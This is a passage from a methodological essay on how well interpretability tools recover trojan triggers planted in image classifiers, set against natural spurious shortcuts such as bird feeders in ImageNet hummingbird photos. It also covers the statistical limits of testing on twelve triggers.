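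The remaining version shows that strength in this sense differs from reliance. With the trigger in 5% of the training images, the network relied on it, as its accuracy was 87% on ordinary images and 13% on images with the trigger. Yet the measured strength was close to zero, and the AUC was 0.61. The networks had probably seen so many triggered images that one more made no difference. When the researchers trained on smaller subsets, the strength rose and the AUC reached 0.99.

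By contrast, if a natural shortcut such as water appears behind thousands of waterbirds, one more such photograph will hardly change the network, even if it relies on water almost completely. An explainer searches a finished network, so its chance of finding a feature depends on how much the feature changes the output, not on how few training images were needed to teach it. The evidence on strength therefore doesn't establish that trojans are easier to find than natural shortcuts. Some planted triggers, such as the secret chair, which works in 17.6% of cases, are not especially powerful even in the finished network.

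### Cues that are easy to point at

Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would easily recognize. Natural shortcuts are often less convenient. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds in medical data. A plaster or a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion occupies a definite place, but a different scanner can cause a slight shift in colour or brightness that has no definite location. Some artefacts cover tissue that a doctor needs to see. In other cases, the network represents a legitimate feature together with a spurious one, such as the colour patterns of melanoma and natural variation in skin tone.

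Blur and style are the planted cues most like these diffuse artefacts, and explanations have had trouble with both. Results for emojis and hospital tags therefore probably overstate how well explanations would work for scanner effects. An explanation that mixes skin tone with signs of melanoma would also be hard to score, because it would be partly right.

Most tests plant one cue per class, but natural shortcuts can overlap. In ImageNet, many photographs of hummingbirds include a bird feeder, and parts of the feeder look like flowers, which also appear in photographs of bees. Someone who names "flowers" as the shortcut for "hummingbird" may be partly right, but an answer key with only one cue per class can't give partial credit.

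### Starting from shortcuts that nobody planted

The hummingbird example comes from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, in which Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for natural shortcuts. For each class, they used principal component analysis to find the main ways the training images differed in the network's inner activations. This split the class score into components. They made a feature visualization of each promising component, starting from a plain grey image and limiting how much it could change. They used a network trained to resist adversarial noise because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless patterns.

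A researcher then looked at ten components per class, each with its visualization, five training images and their attribution maps. This took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

To check each feature, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that showed it without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers gave the label "hummingbird" to photographs of feeders with no hummingbirds. Some of these photographs showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class.

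This is strong evidence that natural shortcuts exist and that people can find them with the help of an optimized image. It is weaker than evidence from an intervention, because photographs of feeders may share other features, such as garden backgrounds. The researchers also used the component to help find the photographs, which favours pictures the network responds to. Pasting feeders into unrelated photographs would be a cleaner test.

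The study also can't show how much the visualizations contributed. Neuhaus and colleagues say that the components and training images are in principle enough to identify a spurious feature, and that the visualizations mainly help judge whether the feature alone can trigger the class. A comparison with labellers who saw no visualizations would measure their value.

Researchers can use natural shortcuts to confirm what an explainer finds, but they can't count what it misses, because nobody knows how many shortcuts are missing from the list of 322. Planted cues allow that count but can't confirm what the explainer finds, so a thorough evaluation needs both.

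In the chest X-ray experiments by Fathi and colleagues, the baseline search changed planted dots far more often than real support devices, but the classifier also relied on the dots much more, so the experiments don't settle how planted and real cues compare. Pahde and colleagues also study both artificial and real artefacts, in four medical tasks, but their methods use concepts and attribution rather than optimized inputs.

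A fairer comparison would match the two kinds of cue. Researchers could measure how often adding a feeder makes a network predict "hummingbird", plant an object of similar size that makes it predict another class equally often, and run the same explainer on both.

### A hundred judges but twelve triggers

The survey by Casper and colleagues had 100 judges for each method, which is a large sample for measuring how well a method works on a single trigger. If 70 out of 100 people recognize the smiley emoji, the standard error is below 5 percentage points. But a user wants to know how well the method will work on the next trigger, and for that the sample size is the number of triggers tested, which is twelve.

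If a trigger counts as recovered when more than half of the judges choose it, people recovered 6 of the 12 using images from all nine methods together. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all such triggers that people would recover this way is 21% to 79%.

Using percentages instead of pass or fail doesn't help much. The average was 49%, but results for the twelve triggers ranged from 4% to 96%, with a standard deviation of about 36 points. The standard error of the average is therefore 36/√12, or about 10 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 71%. If these twelve triggers were the only ones of interest, the interval would be about 2 points either side of 49%, assuming that each person's answers were independent. More judges would shrink the narrower interval but barely affect the wider one.

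Rankings of methods are fragile for the same reason. RFLA-Perturb averaged 47% and RFLA-Gen 42%, but most people recognized the fork from RFLA-Perturb's images and almost nobody did from RFLA-Gen's. Without the fork, RFLA-Gen would lead by about 46% to 43%.

These intervals also treat the triggers as a random sample, but Casper and colleagues chose them for variety. They planted all the triggers in one network, so we can't tell how much the results would change with another network. Narrowing the interval around 50% to 10 points either side would take about 100 triggers, which should be spread over several networks.

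The small number of test cases also limits the conclusions from Denain and Steinhardt's study, because failing an easy test is strong evidence against a method only if there are enough of them. Caricatures detected one of the four spurious-cue networks, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 1% to 81%.

### Tuning a method to known answers

Once the triggers are public, researchers can try many versions of a method and report the best. Suppose ten versions each have a 50% chance of recovering any given trigger. If their results are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one version recovers nine or more of the twelve triggers. The researchers would then report a success rate of 75% or higher for a method whose true rate is 50%.

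Casper and colleagues ran this risk. They tuned TABOR's settings for their twelve trojans, and they developed RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE after seeing RFLA-Perturb do best on the same trojans. There is little sign that this inflated the scores, since none of these three methods beat RFLA-Perturb on average.

The competition's secret triggers are a better check, because entrants could not adjust their methods to the answers. RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs identified all four, so their success can't be due only to fitting the published triggers. But four is a very small sample, so the 95% interval for each method's success rate runs from 40% to 100%.

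SNAFUE did worse on the secret triggers. In the original survey, 77% of answers based on its images were correct for the published natural objects, but the entrant who used it named only one of the four secret ones. The difference may be due to tuning, or to the survey participants choosing from eight options while the entrant had no list to choose from.

The secret triggers were also natural objects, planted in the same network as the published ones. A method could therefore have become well suited to that network, or to finding household objects, and still have passed. A stricter competition would use new networks and several types of trigger, and would require entrants to submit their final code before receiving the networks.
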